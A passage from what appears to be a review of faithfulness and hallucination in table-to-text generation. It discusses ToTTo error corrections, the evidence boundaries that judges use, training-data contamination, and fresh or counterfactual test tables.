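Joseph Haslet ran for governor in 1804 and 1807 and lost both times, 48% to 52%. The models generated text in which he won. The researchers could only add his party to the table and change the header above his name from "Subject" to "Candidate". After these changes, the larger Llama 2's output had the right winner for 1807 but still listed Haslet as the winner in 1804, even though the percentages were the same in both years.

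The researchers suggest that the T5 models learned this habit from ToTTo's training examples. Politicians with their own Wikipedia articles have usually won an election, so naming the person in the title as the winner will often be right. But the Llama models were not trained on ToTTo in this study and sometimes made the same mistake, so they may have picked up a similar pattern from their general training data. After correction, the smaller Llama 2 still made errors on eight tables of this type, and the larger one on two.

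### How much did the corrections help?

The 210 samples consist of T5-base's 124 faulty outputs and T5-large's 86. The researchers corrected the inputs, ran the models again and counted the errors:

| Type of error | T5-base before | T5-base after | T5-large before | T5-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 62 | 20 | 31 | 12 |
| Wrong name | 13 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
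| Misleading context | 13 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Garbled foreign name | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| All others | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 134 | 51 | 95 | 41 |

Repairing the tables reduced errors by 62% for T5-base and 57% for T5-large. Garbled names remained unchanged because the models' vocabulary lacks some of the letters. Excluding these names, errors fell by 73% for both models.

The researchers also chose 40 of the harder samples, covering every type of fault, and gave them to the two Llama 2 models as well:

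| Before → after correction | T5-base | T5-large | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 48 → 26 | 36 → 17 | 50 → 24 | 45 → 11 |
| Reduction in errors | 46% | 53% | 52% | 76% |
| Added details among the errors | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 5 | 7 → 5 |
| Outputs with an error | 40 → 22 | 34 → 16 | 36 → 19 | 31 → 9 |
| Outputs with an omission but no error | 0 → 6 | 3 → 8 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 8 |
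| Outputs with neither | 0 → 12 | 3 → 16 | 2 → 17 | 5 → 23 |

Correcting the tables didn't remove most of the added details, which made up five of the larger Llama 2's 11 remaining errors. For example, the model gave November 3 as the date of the 1914 Senate elections before and after correction. The date is right, but it isn't in the input. Completing a table removes one reason to guess, but it doesn't stop a model from adding details it learned elsewhere.

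Omissions rose for all four models, partly because the corrected inputs often contained more cells, so the models had more to leave out. In the DeVore example, the larger Llama 2's sentence after the correction names only Fiorina, although the article is about DeVore. The counting rule probably contributed too, because an output with both an error and an omission would move into the omission row once the error was removed, even if the model left out nothing new.

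### Did the corrections cause the improvement?

In some individual examples, correcting the input clearly changed the output. The larger Llama 2 gave Norton 90% once that number was in its input, and the Minnesota sentences changed sides once the words "No" and "Yes" were there. Adding missing cells removed every error of this kind for both T5 models and the larger Llama 2. The overall percentages are less reliable for several reasons.

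The researchers chose the samples because T5 had made errors on them, so some of those errors could have disappeared after any change to the input. If a model misdescribes certain tables in half of the ways they could be written, and a researcher rewrites only the failed cases without adding information, about half of the errors will disappear. Rerunning the model on an identical input wouldn't reveal this effect if it always produced the same output. A control would need harmless edits, such as listing the candidates in a different order, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't correct the inputs of tables that the models had already described properly, so it can't show how many new errors the corrections would introduce.

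This problem is smaller for the Llama models, because the samples came from T5's failures and not their own. But their prompts changed along with the tables. One prompt for the original tables instructed the model to write a one-sentence summary using only information in the input. A common prompt for the corrected tables instructed it to identify each candidate's party and votes, and to "determine the winner based on the highest number of votes". That instruction could prevent a model from declaring the loser the winner even with the original table. Wrong words, which include "won" for "lost", fell from 22 to 5 for the larger Llama 2.

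One input, for Sanetomi Sanjō, a Japanese prime minister who died at 53, came from a list of prime ministers by lifespan. The larger Llama 2 called him the "longest-lived". After the researchers added his 60 days in office to the prompt, the Llama models stopped making that mistake but added other unsupported details. The researchers then revised the prompt until those disappeared too.

The T5 models used no prompt, so their results are a fairer test of the corrections. On the same 40 samples, their errors fell by 46% and 53%, about as much as the smaller Llama 2's. The larger Llama 2's errors fell by 76%, which could be due to the corrected tables, the new prompts, a more capable model or all three.

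Many corrections also simplified the table as well as repairing a fault. The new version of the 2014 Senate table separated the values and dropped the minor candidates, which left fewer numbers that the models could mix up. The researchers also cut a list of 435 members of Congress to 20 rows.

Finally, one author did nearly all the annotation, and the study doesn't mention hiding which outputs came from corrected tables. Two other people annotated 60 outputs, but that doesn't rule out bias in the rest. The title of the list of members of Congress refers to the 67th Congress, but after correction both T5-large and the larger Llama 2 wrote "65th". The researchers describe the errors in both sentences as fixed, so they overlooked this one unless it is a misprint.

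A later experiment on answering questions about tables has a better control. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models the same questions about three versions of each of 154 tables. The first version contained errors such as missing or implausible values, the second had those errors marked but not fixed, and the third had them fixed. Marking the errors had small and uncertain effects. When the models could run code, they were 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points more accurate with the repaired tables than with the marked ones.

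The marked tables show that changing a table's text or drawing attention to its faults doesn't by itself produce the improvement. However, the marked and repaired versions each came with a different notice to the model, while the original came with none. The task was also different, and the errors were artificial. Even so, the result makes it more likely that repairs caused much of the improvement on ToTTo.

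A repeat of the 2024 study could settle most of the remaining doubts by testing each model on the original and corrected tables, using both prompts with each. It would also need some harmless edits, some tables that the models had described correctly, and annotators who didn't know which version they were judging.

### Is an invented number the model's fault or the data's?

The annotators and the model were both at fault in the case of Norton's table. The annotators should have highlighted her share, because no writer could have given the full result without it. But the model could have written a faithful sentence about Simonds's 7.54% instead of inventing 22.38%. A faithful model given a poor input should say only what that input supports.

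Correcting a table and running the model again helps to separate the causes of an error, but it doesn't always show whether the table or the model was at fault. If the error remains when the table is complete, as it did for Haslet, the model has misread the table. If the error disappears, the original table may have lacked necessary information, as in the Minnesota referendum, or it may have been complete but hard for the model to read, as in the 2014 Senate elections. The model was at fault in the Senate case, even though changing the data fixed the error, because a person could have described the original table correctly.

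The two kinds of fault need different remedies. A company that generates reports from its own election database can make sure every candidate has a vote total, which is probably easier than retraining a model. Someone testing faithfulness shouldn't discard faulty inputs, because they show what a model does when it lacks a fact, but should report those results separately from the results for complete tables. Otherwise a model could look worse just because its test set had more gaps.

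### Do newer models admit that a cell is missing?

Most later tests remove something from a table, then ask a model a question whose answer depends on it. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, researchers deleted one relevant cell from each set of tables. Two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, mentioned the missing data in 57% and 60% of answers that required looking up a value, but in only 44% of those that required a sum. The researchers had told the models in the prompt that each question had "only one correct answer", which may have made the models less likely to mention a problem.

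*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the tables in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, tested models on larger tables with some cells blanked out. The prompt included a warning to look for missing data. Using code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on the complete tables but only 50.9% on those with blanks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.9% to 73.6%. A model could still reach the correct answers by working out the missing value or excluding the row, so the test measures how well models work around gaps, not whether they recognize when they shouldn't answer.

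In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly by altering spreadsheets and data files so that questions no longer had a supportable answer. Ten experts helped check the altered versions. A model got full credit for refusing or asking for clarification and giving the right reason, and half credit for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, averaging 24.2%, but gave no valid refusal in about two-thirds of cases.

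Across all eight models, the average score was 16.5% when information was missing and 0.5% when it conflicted, for example because two different columns had the same header. Models seem to detect an absent column far more often than an ambiguous one. Adding a warning about such faults to the prompt raised scores, but they remained low.

Some models may detect a problem without reporting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable questions from unsolvable ones but often fail to say that a question has no answer. On one of the two datasets in *TrustDABench*, however, about three-quarters of the failures were confident answers with no sign that the model had detected a problem.

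The required answer format also affects how often models invent missing information. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social-media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it made one up in all 40 trials. When the form included an "insufficient evidence" option, it never did. Most of the other models invented reactions even in prose, and nine smaller open-weight models usually ignored the extra option.

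An election template that requires a vote total for each candidate could lead a model to invent totals missing from the table. A sentence about an election doesn't require a vote total, so the format is a weaker explanation when a model invents one there.

Describing a table also differs from answering a question because the writer can skip a missing value without mentioning that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts a response as abstaining only if it expresses uncertainty, admits ignorance or points out a problem with the question. "Thomas Hale received 4,990 votes" does none of these, but it faithfully describes the Millbrook table when Ortiz's total is missing. A low score on a question-answering test therefore doesn't show how often the same model would invent a number in a description.

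Researchers could use ToTTo to test whether a model makes up numbers when a cell is missing. A program could remove one candidate's votes from a complete table, ask the model for a description, and flag any number that isn't in the remaining cells and doesn't follow from them. Running the same model on the complete table would show whether it describes the election correctly when nothing is missing.

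## How much of the Wikipedia page should count as evidence?

A researcher can remove a candidate's vote total from a table and check whether the model invents one, but first has to decide which parts of the page the model may use. If the article's opening paragraph gives the missing total, a sentence that states it is supported by the page, though not by the table. Evaluations of Wikipedia tables have used different rules for what counts as evidence, so they count different sentences as hallucinations.

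### One sentence under different boundaries

One ToTTo table lists an American football player's statistics, with a row for each year from 1983 to 1993 and a row of totals at the bottom. The reference sentence names the player, Craig, and gives his totals over "eleven NFL seasons": 8,189 yards from running with the ball, 566 catches and 4,911 yards from those catches. Suppose that the highlighted cells are those three totals:

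| Evidence allowed | What it adds | Still unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted cells with column headers | The three figures and what they measure | That they are totals, the eleven seasons, the NFL, Craig's name |
| The rest of the same row | The label "Totals" | The eleven seasons, the NFL, Craig's name |
| The whole table | Eleven yearly rows | The NFL, Craig's name |
| The table and page metadata | Craig's name in the page title, the league in the section title | Nothing |
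| The full article | Nothing the sentence needs | Nothing |

Counting the page metadata as evidence changes the verdict from unsupported to supported. But the best models of 2020 received the titles without the rest of the table, so their input supported the name and the league but not "eleven".

An evaluator can also count common knowledge as evidence, whichever of these boundaries they use. A football fan would recognise "SF", "RAI" and "MIN" in the team column as NFL teams, so a mention of the league might count as supported even without the section title. The player's name would still be unsupported, because hardly anyone would recognise him from his yardage.

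A model added a day and month to its sentence about Algeria's 2007 election. The full Wikipedia article matters more in this case. It almost certainly gives the date of the election, so the sentence would pass if the article counted as evidence.

However, allowing the full article as evidence would make the test circular. ToTTo's sentences come from Wikipedia, and in about two-thirds of the candidate pairs, the sentence and the table came from the same page. An annotator deleted Gabriele Becker's under-23 title because the table didn't support it, but the full article would support it because it contains the original sentence. In the other third, the two came from different pages, so an evaluator would also have to choose which article to use. The full article is a reasonable source for checking whether a claim is true, but not for checking whether a model kept to the table.

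### How much do ToTTo's sentences depend on the page?

Parikh, Wang and colleagues examined 100 reference sentences and recorded what a reader needs besides the table's cells:

| Needed | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Page title | 82% |
| Section title | 19% |
| Section text supplied with the table | 3% |
| Background information | 12% |

Some sentences needed more than one of these. The sample is small, so the true share of sentences that need background information could be from about 7% to 20%. The page title matters so often because a table in an article about a person seldom repeats that person's name.

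They also measured how much the titles helped the BERT-to-BERT model pretrained only on books:

| Input | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted cells with titles | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Highlighted cells without titles | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Full table with titles | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| Full table without titles | 20.9 | 22.2 |

All four versions left out the section text, which was usually missing or irrelevant. Removing the titles from the highlighted-cell version lowered BLEU by 7 points and PARENT by 10. Although 82% of the references need the page title, the loss seems modest because a title often supplies only a name, and one wrong name has little effect on a score based on shared words.

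According to the reference sentence in one example, Michael Pillarella plays Tommy in the 2012 film *Pizza Bagel*. The model named Pillarella when it was given the highlighted cells and the titles, but without the titles it wrote that "harris" played the role. The rest of that sentence was right, but nothing in the input identified the actor. A faithful sentence could have given the film, year and role without naming the actor.

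BLEU would still score the false sentence higher against this reference alone, because the false sentence shares six consecutive words with the reference and the correct one shares at most three.

The model that received the full table and the titles named a third actor, "groff", even though its input contained the evidence it needed. Adding the page title to the input makes a faithful sentence about Pillarella possible but doesn't guarantee one.

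ToTTo's version of PARENT checks precision against the whole table, but its published definition doesn't mention the page title. A program that follows that definition would give "Pillarella" credit only if the name appeared in a reference or somewhere in the table.

### Does giving the model the whole table help?

In principle, giving a model the whole table can only add support, since the model can then count Craig's seasons. In 2020, however, doing so made the scores much worse. One likely reason is that BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The median ToTTo table has 87 cells, which can fill that limit once each cell has its separators, and the average table has 207.

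The full table also made the task harder. The model had to find about three marked cells among dozens and work out from their positions which headers applied to them. In the shorter input, a program had already attached each cell's headers.

The full-table model made both selection and counting errors. When describing American football player Travis Kelce's last college season, it wrote that he caught 76 passes for 1,612 yards in 2011. The model given only the highlighted cells correctly wrote that he caught 45 passes for 722 yards in 2012. The 1956 Grand Prix motorcycle season had six races, but the full-table model wrote "1966" and "seven", even though it had the rows to count.

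Many recent models accept 128,000 tokens or more, so nearly every ToTTo table now fits in their input. Onderková and colleagues gave six language models whole Wikipedia tables with no highlighted cells, though they limited the tables to about 3,000 characters.

Fitting a table into the input doesn't ensure that a model reads it accurately. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NeedleInATable*, asked models to return the contents of a single cell. Some questions gave the cell's row and column numbers, and others described it in words, such as the result on a particular date. On ordinary Wikipedia tables in a plain-text format, the results were:

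| Model | Cell given by position | Cell described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 81.0% |

The researchers also cropped tables to fixed sizes, from 8 rows by 8 columns to 32 by 32, and asked models for cells by position. Accuracy fell as the tables grew. The models, including GPT-4o, did better on the first and last rows than on the middle ones.

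Other studies found a similar decline. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B fell steadily as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, and fell most sharply beyond about 35,000 to 50,000. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) reports that language models answered questions reasonably well on short tables but much worse on long ones, and that every kind of system tested had difficulty with tables of more than 20 columns.

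*Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested models on general long-input tasks. Training on tables improved results on inputs longer than 16,000 tokens, but performance on most tests still fell gradually as inputs got longer.

These results probably overstate the problem for ToTTo. Its median table is only slightly larger than the smallest in the cropping experiment and far smaller than any in *RUST-BENCH*. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o suggests that models with step-by-step reasoning read tables better. Giving a current model the whole table is therefore unlikely to hurt its performance as much on an ordinary ToTTo example, although very long tables may still cause errors.

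None of these studies repeats the 2020 comparison. A direct test would give one current model the titles and highlighted cells, then the titles and the whole table with the same cells marked. People would then judge how faithful both sets of sentences are.

### What happens when a dataset supplies more of the article?

Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel (2020), in *WikiTableT*, built a dataset of about 1.5 million Wikipedia sections in which a model writes a whole section from three kinds of data:

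- **Article data** come from the infobox and from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and are the same for every section of an article.
- **Title data** give the titles of the article and section.
- **Section data** list names, dates and linked pages that a program found in the section's own text.

The section data therefore come from the text the model has to reproduce, but without the relations between the items. One section about the American football player LeSean McCoy describes a tweet in which he gave away the plot of an Avengers film. Its data include "Twitter", "Spoiler (media)" and "Marvel Cinematic Universe", but nothing that connects them. One model used names from the input to describe events that were not in it, writing that he was suspended for two games for "violating the Marvel Cinematic Universe" and "cleared of all charges on Twitter".

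Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel also trained models with part of the data missing:

| Data supplied with the titles | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| Article and section data | 14.7 | 35.8 |
| Section data only | 13.4 | 31.7 |
| Article data only | 8.4 | 20.8 |

Section data helped more than article data, and using both worked best. But someone writing a new section wouldn't already have a list of everything it would mention, so the benefit of section data doesn't show how much ordinary context from the page would help.

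### When the judge and the model have different evidence

Let M be the evidence the model received, J the evidence the judge uses, and s the sentence. A mismatch can cause two kinds of mistake:

- False error: M ⊨ s, but not J ⊨ s.
- Hidden error: J ⊨ s, but not M ⊨ s.

The *Pizza Bagel* sentence can illustrate both. If a model copies "Pillarella" from the page title but the judge sees only the table, the judge may mark a supported name as a hallucination. If a model guesses "Pillarella" without seeing the title, but the judge sees it, the judge will accept a name the model had no basis for. For example, if a model without titles names a person in 100 sentences and guesses correctly in 20, a judge with the titles would accept those 20 names, even though none of the 100 has support in the model's input.

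Published evaluations have used several combinations:

| Study | What the model received | What judges could use |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh, Wang and colleagues | Highlighted cells, headers and titles | The table or another reference |
| *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* | Highlighted cells, headers and titles | The same, plus other cells in the highlighted rows |
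| Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel | Article, section and title data | Article data only |
| Onderková and colleagues | The whole table | The whole table |

ToTTo's raters could miss errors when they accepted details from another reference. If a model didn't receive the yearly rows and guessed that Craig played eleven seasons, a rater could find "eleven" in a reference and accept it. Removing the references wouldn't have been enough to catch the guess, because the raters could also have counted the rows. They would have needed to see only the shorter input that the model received.

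*Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* uses a narrower boundary. Under its guidelines, annotators consider unhighlighted cells in the same row as a highlighted one, because a meaningful sentence may need them, but do not expect the model to use other unhighlighted values.

The same-row rule can also hide a guess. Eleanor Holmes Norton's missing 90% share of the vote was in the same row as her highlighted name, so the annotators would have had no reason to object if the model had guessed it. The rule works for finding sentences that misdescribe the table, but it can't show whether the model invented the number.

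Raters in the *WikiTableT* evaluation judged faithfulness against less evidence than the model had. In a passage about the comic-book character Wolfsbane, the examples of article data include her birth name and her membership of the X-Men, while Muir Island and a group called the Reavers appear in the section data. A rater who saw only the article data couldn't confirm that the input mentioned Muir Island or the Reavers, or detect an invented battle involving them.

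Raters scored passages from 1 to 5 and were to give a 4 if the article data supported some of the text and didn't contradict the rest, so a passage could score well despite many invented events. The human-written passages averaged 3.8, and all three versions of the model averaged 3.9. These nearly equal scores are weak evidence that the model was as faithful to its full input as the human writers.

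The best way to test faithfulness is to give judges exactly the input the model received, including the titles and any cell highlighting. Evaluators who also want to know whether the generated sentence is accurate about the whole table can check that separately and report a second figure.

### How much common knowledge should judges allow?

Judges need some knowledge of their own even when they all have the same evidence. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020) studied this in *INFOTABS*, using 23,738 short statements about 2,540 Wikipedia infoboxes. Paid workers wrote statements that were true, false or possibly true given the infobox.

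The infobox for the sport of dressage has the row "Mixed gender: Yes". The dataset treats "both men and women compete" as supported, even though no row states it in those words, because a reader who knows what the label means can infer it.

Three graduate students examined the reasoning behind 160 statements in the development set. They found that 48.75% required common sense or world knowledge, compared with 25.72% in MultiNLI, a dataset of ordinary sentence pairs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that tables require more of this knowledge because they often leave out what kind of thing they describe and how their entries relate. A judge who allowed no outside knowledge would therefore reject many natural descriptions of an infobox.

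Their guidelines separate well-known facts and common sense from other information that isn't in the table. If a table lists Madrid and Brussels as places where John lived, common knowledge doesn't show that he lived longer in Madrid. Calling him "tall" is a matter of opinion if the table gives his height as six feet, but common sense if it gives eight feet.

The boundary is less clear in practice. For example, they count it as common sense that someone born in New York in May was "born in summer", but many New Yorkers would call May spring. When five workers labelled each statement in the development set, all five agreed on only about a third of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.46. Some of the disagreement must have had other causes, but evaluators can't assume that everyone has the same idea of common knowledge.

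Judges also need to know whether a table is complete. Gupta and colleagues assumed that each row lists everything relevant, so they treated the record labels in a band's infobox as its only labels. Craig's "eleven NFL seasons" depends on a similar assumption, because a missing row would make the count wrong.

A table can be complete for one subject but lack information about others. Onderková and colleagues describe a table of the awards won by the film *Bird*. A model wrote that *Bird* had won the most awards of any film at the Sudbury festival, but the table contained no other films to compare it with.

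Election tables often omit minor candidates in the same way. A judge who assumed that Norton's table was complete could wrongly accept a sentence calling her election a two-candidate race. The percentages in the table add up to less than 100, so the judge could catch the mistake without reading the rest of the page.

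## Can these datasets separate reading a table from remembering Wikipedia?

A judge who has the same evidence as the model can decide whether a sentence is faithful, but not how the model arrived at it. Language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, the source of every table in WikiBio and ToTTo. If a model correctly gives Eleanor Holmes Norton's share of the vote in the 1996 election, the figure may have come from the table or from the Wikipedia page in its training data.

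Contamination is the presence of test tables, or the pages they come from, in a model's training data. Its effect depends on the input. Suppose that a model remembers Norton's 90% and writes that figure whatever the table says:

| Norton's share in the input | Verdict on "90%" |
|---|---|
| 90% | Faithful, although the model didn't need the table |
| Missing | True but unfaithful |
| Changed to 60% | Contradicts the input |

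Ordinary tests leave the tables unchanged, so a model can seem better at reading them than it is by recalling facts from Wikipedia. If a value is removed or altered, a model that still gives the remembered value makes an error that the test can detect.

Models released since 2020 may also have seen ToTTo itself, apart from its private test references.

### A baseline that had read only books

ToTTo's two BERT-to-BERT baselines offer an early test for contamination, because only one was pretrained on Wikipedia. Parikh, Wang and colleagues considered the other, which was pretrained only on books, the more correct baseline.

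The two versions had almost the same BLEU scores, both overall and on tables with unfamiliar headers. If memory of the original sentences had helped, the Wikipedia version would be expected to match more of the references' wording. It was also less faithful on the tables with unfamiliar headers, at 66.6% compared with 74.2%.

The raters' rules should have favoured a model with a good memory, because they accepted any detail that a reference supported.

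The gap on unfamiliar tables doesn't establish that training on Wikipedia makes a model less faithful. It was the only significant difference across about a dozen measures, and the Wikipedia version did slightly better on familiar headers. The two versions were also trained on different amounts and kinds of text.

The comparison also reveals little about current models. BERT has at most 340 million parameters, so it can store far less of Wikipedia than a model hundreds of times larger. To repeat the experiment with a large model, a developer would have to train it twice, once with Wikipedia and once without Wikipedia or the many copies of its text on other websites.

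### Asking a model what it already knows

It is much cheaper to question a finished model about the data. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, did this for eight well-known public datasets, none of them made for table-to-text generation:

1. Take a row and hide about 20% of its columns.
2. Offer the model five sets of values for the hidden cells, only one of which is real. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.
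3. Ask the same kind of question about altered versions of the dataset. One version shuffles each column separately, which keeps the usual values but breaks up the rows. Another replaces column names and categories with meaningless codes.

They also showed models five complete rows and asked which one was real. By their test, at least some models had prior knowledge of four datasets, which covered Titanic passengers, incomes, credit card clients and iris flowers. Larger models generally showed stronger signs of this knowledge.

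A model can retain information about a dataset without being able to reproduce its rows. Five models failed to reproduce a single row of the income data in 250 attempts, yet all five scored above chance on the multiple-choice questions about it.

However, a model can beat chance without having seen the dataset. Someone who had never read the Titanic's passenger list could guess that a third-class passenger paid a low fare. Accuracy on the Titanic data stayed fairly high when the columns were shuffled, so part of the models' advantage came from knowing which values were common. Accuracy fell substantially when codes replaced the names and categories.

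The same questions would work for election tables. A researcher could hide Norton's 134,996 votes and ask the model to pick the number from five totals. If the model regularly picks the right total for real elections, its descriptions of those tables are poor evidence that it reads them. Silvestri and colleagues point out that failing the test wouldn't prove that a model had never seen the tables. Their method also doesn't measure how much prior knowledge raises a model's score on another task.

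### Collecting tables newer than the model

Onderková and colleagues avoid the problem by using tables that didn't exist when the model was trained. Their program, FreshTab, collects them in three steps:

1. It searches Wikidata for pages likely to contain tables, such as those about elections, sports competitions and new books. It looks for events that took place after a chosen date and for pages that editors created after that date.
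2. It downloads the tables, removes footnotes and empty rows, discards tables that are too small or mostly blank, and keeps one per page.
3. It selects tables to give the desired mix of sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

The program checks when each page was created because the model could have already seen an old page, even if it was edited recently. It can collect a new set every month. These sets have no reference sentences because people couldn't write them quickly enough. Between February and May 2025, the program found 531 English pages with suitable tables, 142 of them about politics.

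The researchers compared these tables with older ones from LogicNLG, which all their models could have seen in training:

| Set | Tables | Sport | Politics | Culture | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 73 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| New, same mix | 100 | 73 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| New, balanced | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Six models wrote five statements about each table. They were Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small 3, Gemma 3 and two reasoning models, Magistral and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. In one experiment, the researchers told the models what type of statement to write, such as a count, a comparison or a negative statement. In the other, the models chose the types themselves.

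For the human evaluation, the researchers took 50 tables from each set and the statements four models generated about them. Annotators highlighted each error and labelled its type. Each annotator also saw a few statements about unrelated tables as an attention check.

The table below gives TAPEX scores for statements of an assigned type and the number of errors that people marked in 250 statements from each model:

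| | TAPEX: old | TAPEX: new, same mix | TAPEX: new, balanced | Errors: old | Errors: new, same mix | Errors: new, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 83.4 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 125 | 94 | 109 |
| Llama | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.7 | 139 | 121 | 128 |
| Qwen | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 150 | 127 | 133 |
| DeepSeek | 84.6 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 125 | 102 | 110 |

According to TAPEX, all four models did worse on the new tables. According to people, all four made fewer errors on them.

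### Why the scores fell but the errors didn't rise

TAPEX is weak evidence that the models relied on memory. When the old and new tables covered the same mix of subjects, the drop from old to new was not statistically significant for any of the six models, whether or not the models chose their own statement types.

The mix of assigned statement types also differed between the sets. The types for the old tables came from LogicNLG's human-written sentences, while the researchers chose those for the new tables at random. Negative statements and statements about every row made up about 7% of the requests for the old tables and 21% for the new ones, and TAPEX usually gave both types low scores. With the old mix of types, scores on the new tables would have been 85.1 for Gemma, 84.6 for Llama, 83.3 for Qwen and 82.9 for DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek's would still have been lower than on the old tables.

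TAPAS scores fell further, by 8 to 12 points for these four models. But when the models chose their own types, only Llama's TAPAS score fell by more than a fraction of a point. The verifiers might also be contaminated, because both were trained on TabFact, the source of LogicNLG's tables and sentences. They may judge statements about those tables more easily than statements about new ones.

Both verifiers correlated only weakly with human judgments, at 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX. Llama 3.3's judgments correlated more strongly, at 0.53, and showed few significant differences between old and new tables.

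The human results don't prove that memory is unimportant either. Total errors fell by 18%, from 539 on the old tables to 444 on the new ones with the same mix, partly because the models attempted easier statements. A model might count the television episodes with ratings above 16% on an old table, but on a new one it was more likely to write something like "France is in qualifying group D", which takes only one lookup. Onderková and colleagues suggest that the models were following patterns they had already seen for the old tables. If so, contamination led the models to attempt harder statements without making those statements more accurate.

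Incorrect statements fell from 300 to 226, but the number of details that annotators couldn't check against the table barely changed, from 69 to 71. If the models had often added remembered facts to the old tables, annotators should have found more uncheckable details there. However, a model could invent details about a new table as often as it recalls them for an old one, and the count wouldn't distinguish invented details from recalled ones.

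A fairer comparison would match old and new tables by subject, size and type of statement. People would then judge the statements without knowing which tables were new.

### Was a balanced mix of subjects harder?

By both measures, the models did worse on the balanced set than on the new tables dominated by sport. Errors rose from 444 to 480, and the four models' TAPEX scores fell by 2.5 to 5.6 points. More than half of DeepSeek's fall came from empty outputs, which rose from 3% to 7%.

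The evidence that sport was the easy subject is weaker. Every model got better TAPEX scores on sport than on the hardest subject when the researchers assigned the types. But annotators found about 44 incorrect or misleading claims per 100 statements on sport in the balanced set, compared with 36 for other subjects, 32 for politics and 26 for culture. This part of the sample contained only 11 sports tables and 13 politics tables, so a few difficult tables could have changed the order.

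For politics, the rate ranged from 22 per 100 statements for Gemma to 37 for Qwen. The older sample had only three politics tables, too few to show how well a model describes elections.

### What a new table doesn't remove

With new tables, a model can't remember the results, but it can still use what it knows about the people involved. Suppose Maria Ortiz won an election in Millbrook before the model's training ended and won again afterwards. Given a new table that lists only candidates and votes, the model could write that she "was re-elected". That would be true but unfaithful, because the table doesn't show that she had won before.

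A new page can also contain old information. Onderková and colleagues found one English article translated from an existing article in another language, but they did not check how common such pages are.

The tables in this experiment may be in the training data of models trained since the spring of 2025, so a fair test of a current model needs more recent tables.

### Changing the facts

Researchers can also alter familiar facts to make them unfamiliar. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) took 70 sets of facts about people from Wikidata, each with seven linked facts, such as a person's birthplace or parents. They made a counterfactual version by replacing names and values with real ones of the same kind, and a fictional version by replacing them with ones GPT-3 had invented.

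Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, illustrate the three versions with a single fact:

| Version | Person | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Barack Obama | 1961 |
| Counterfactual | Lady Gaga | 1961 |
| Fictional | Wonyer Lator | 4397 |

A model that knows Lady Gaga's real birth year has to ignore that year to describe the counterfactual input faithfully, but it can't know anything about Wonyer Lator.

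Axelsson and Skantze asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to put all 210 sets into English. They checked what happened to each of the 490 facts in each version and whether the text added anything:

| Version | Expressed | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

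The model contradicted or left out about 4% of the facts in every version, but it contradicted more of the true facts and left out more of the fictional ones. If its main problem had been replacing false facts with remembered true ones, contradictions should have been most common in the counterfactual version.

The additions are more informative. They were about as common for invented people as for real ones, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. In all three versions, the model sometimes wrote that a person was "survived by" a relative with no basis in the input. It can't have remembered this about someone who doesn't exist, so it must have learned that biographies often include such phrases. The same mechanism leads models to add nationalities to WikiBio infoboxes.

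With only 70 texts per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect of memory. The researchers also did the final checking themselves, because crowdworkers' agreement on whether the text expressed each fact was barely above chance (kappa of 0.016).

### The GEM 2024 shared task

The shared task used the same three versions on a larger scale. Teams submitted systems that described sets of two to seven facts, some from the WebNLG dataset and some newly collected from Wikidata. At least two people rated every English output from 1 to 7 on several criteria, including whether it contained only information from the input.

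These are the average ratings on that criterion for the six systems that described every set:

| System | Main components | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and Mistral 7B | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
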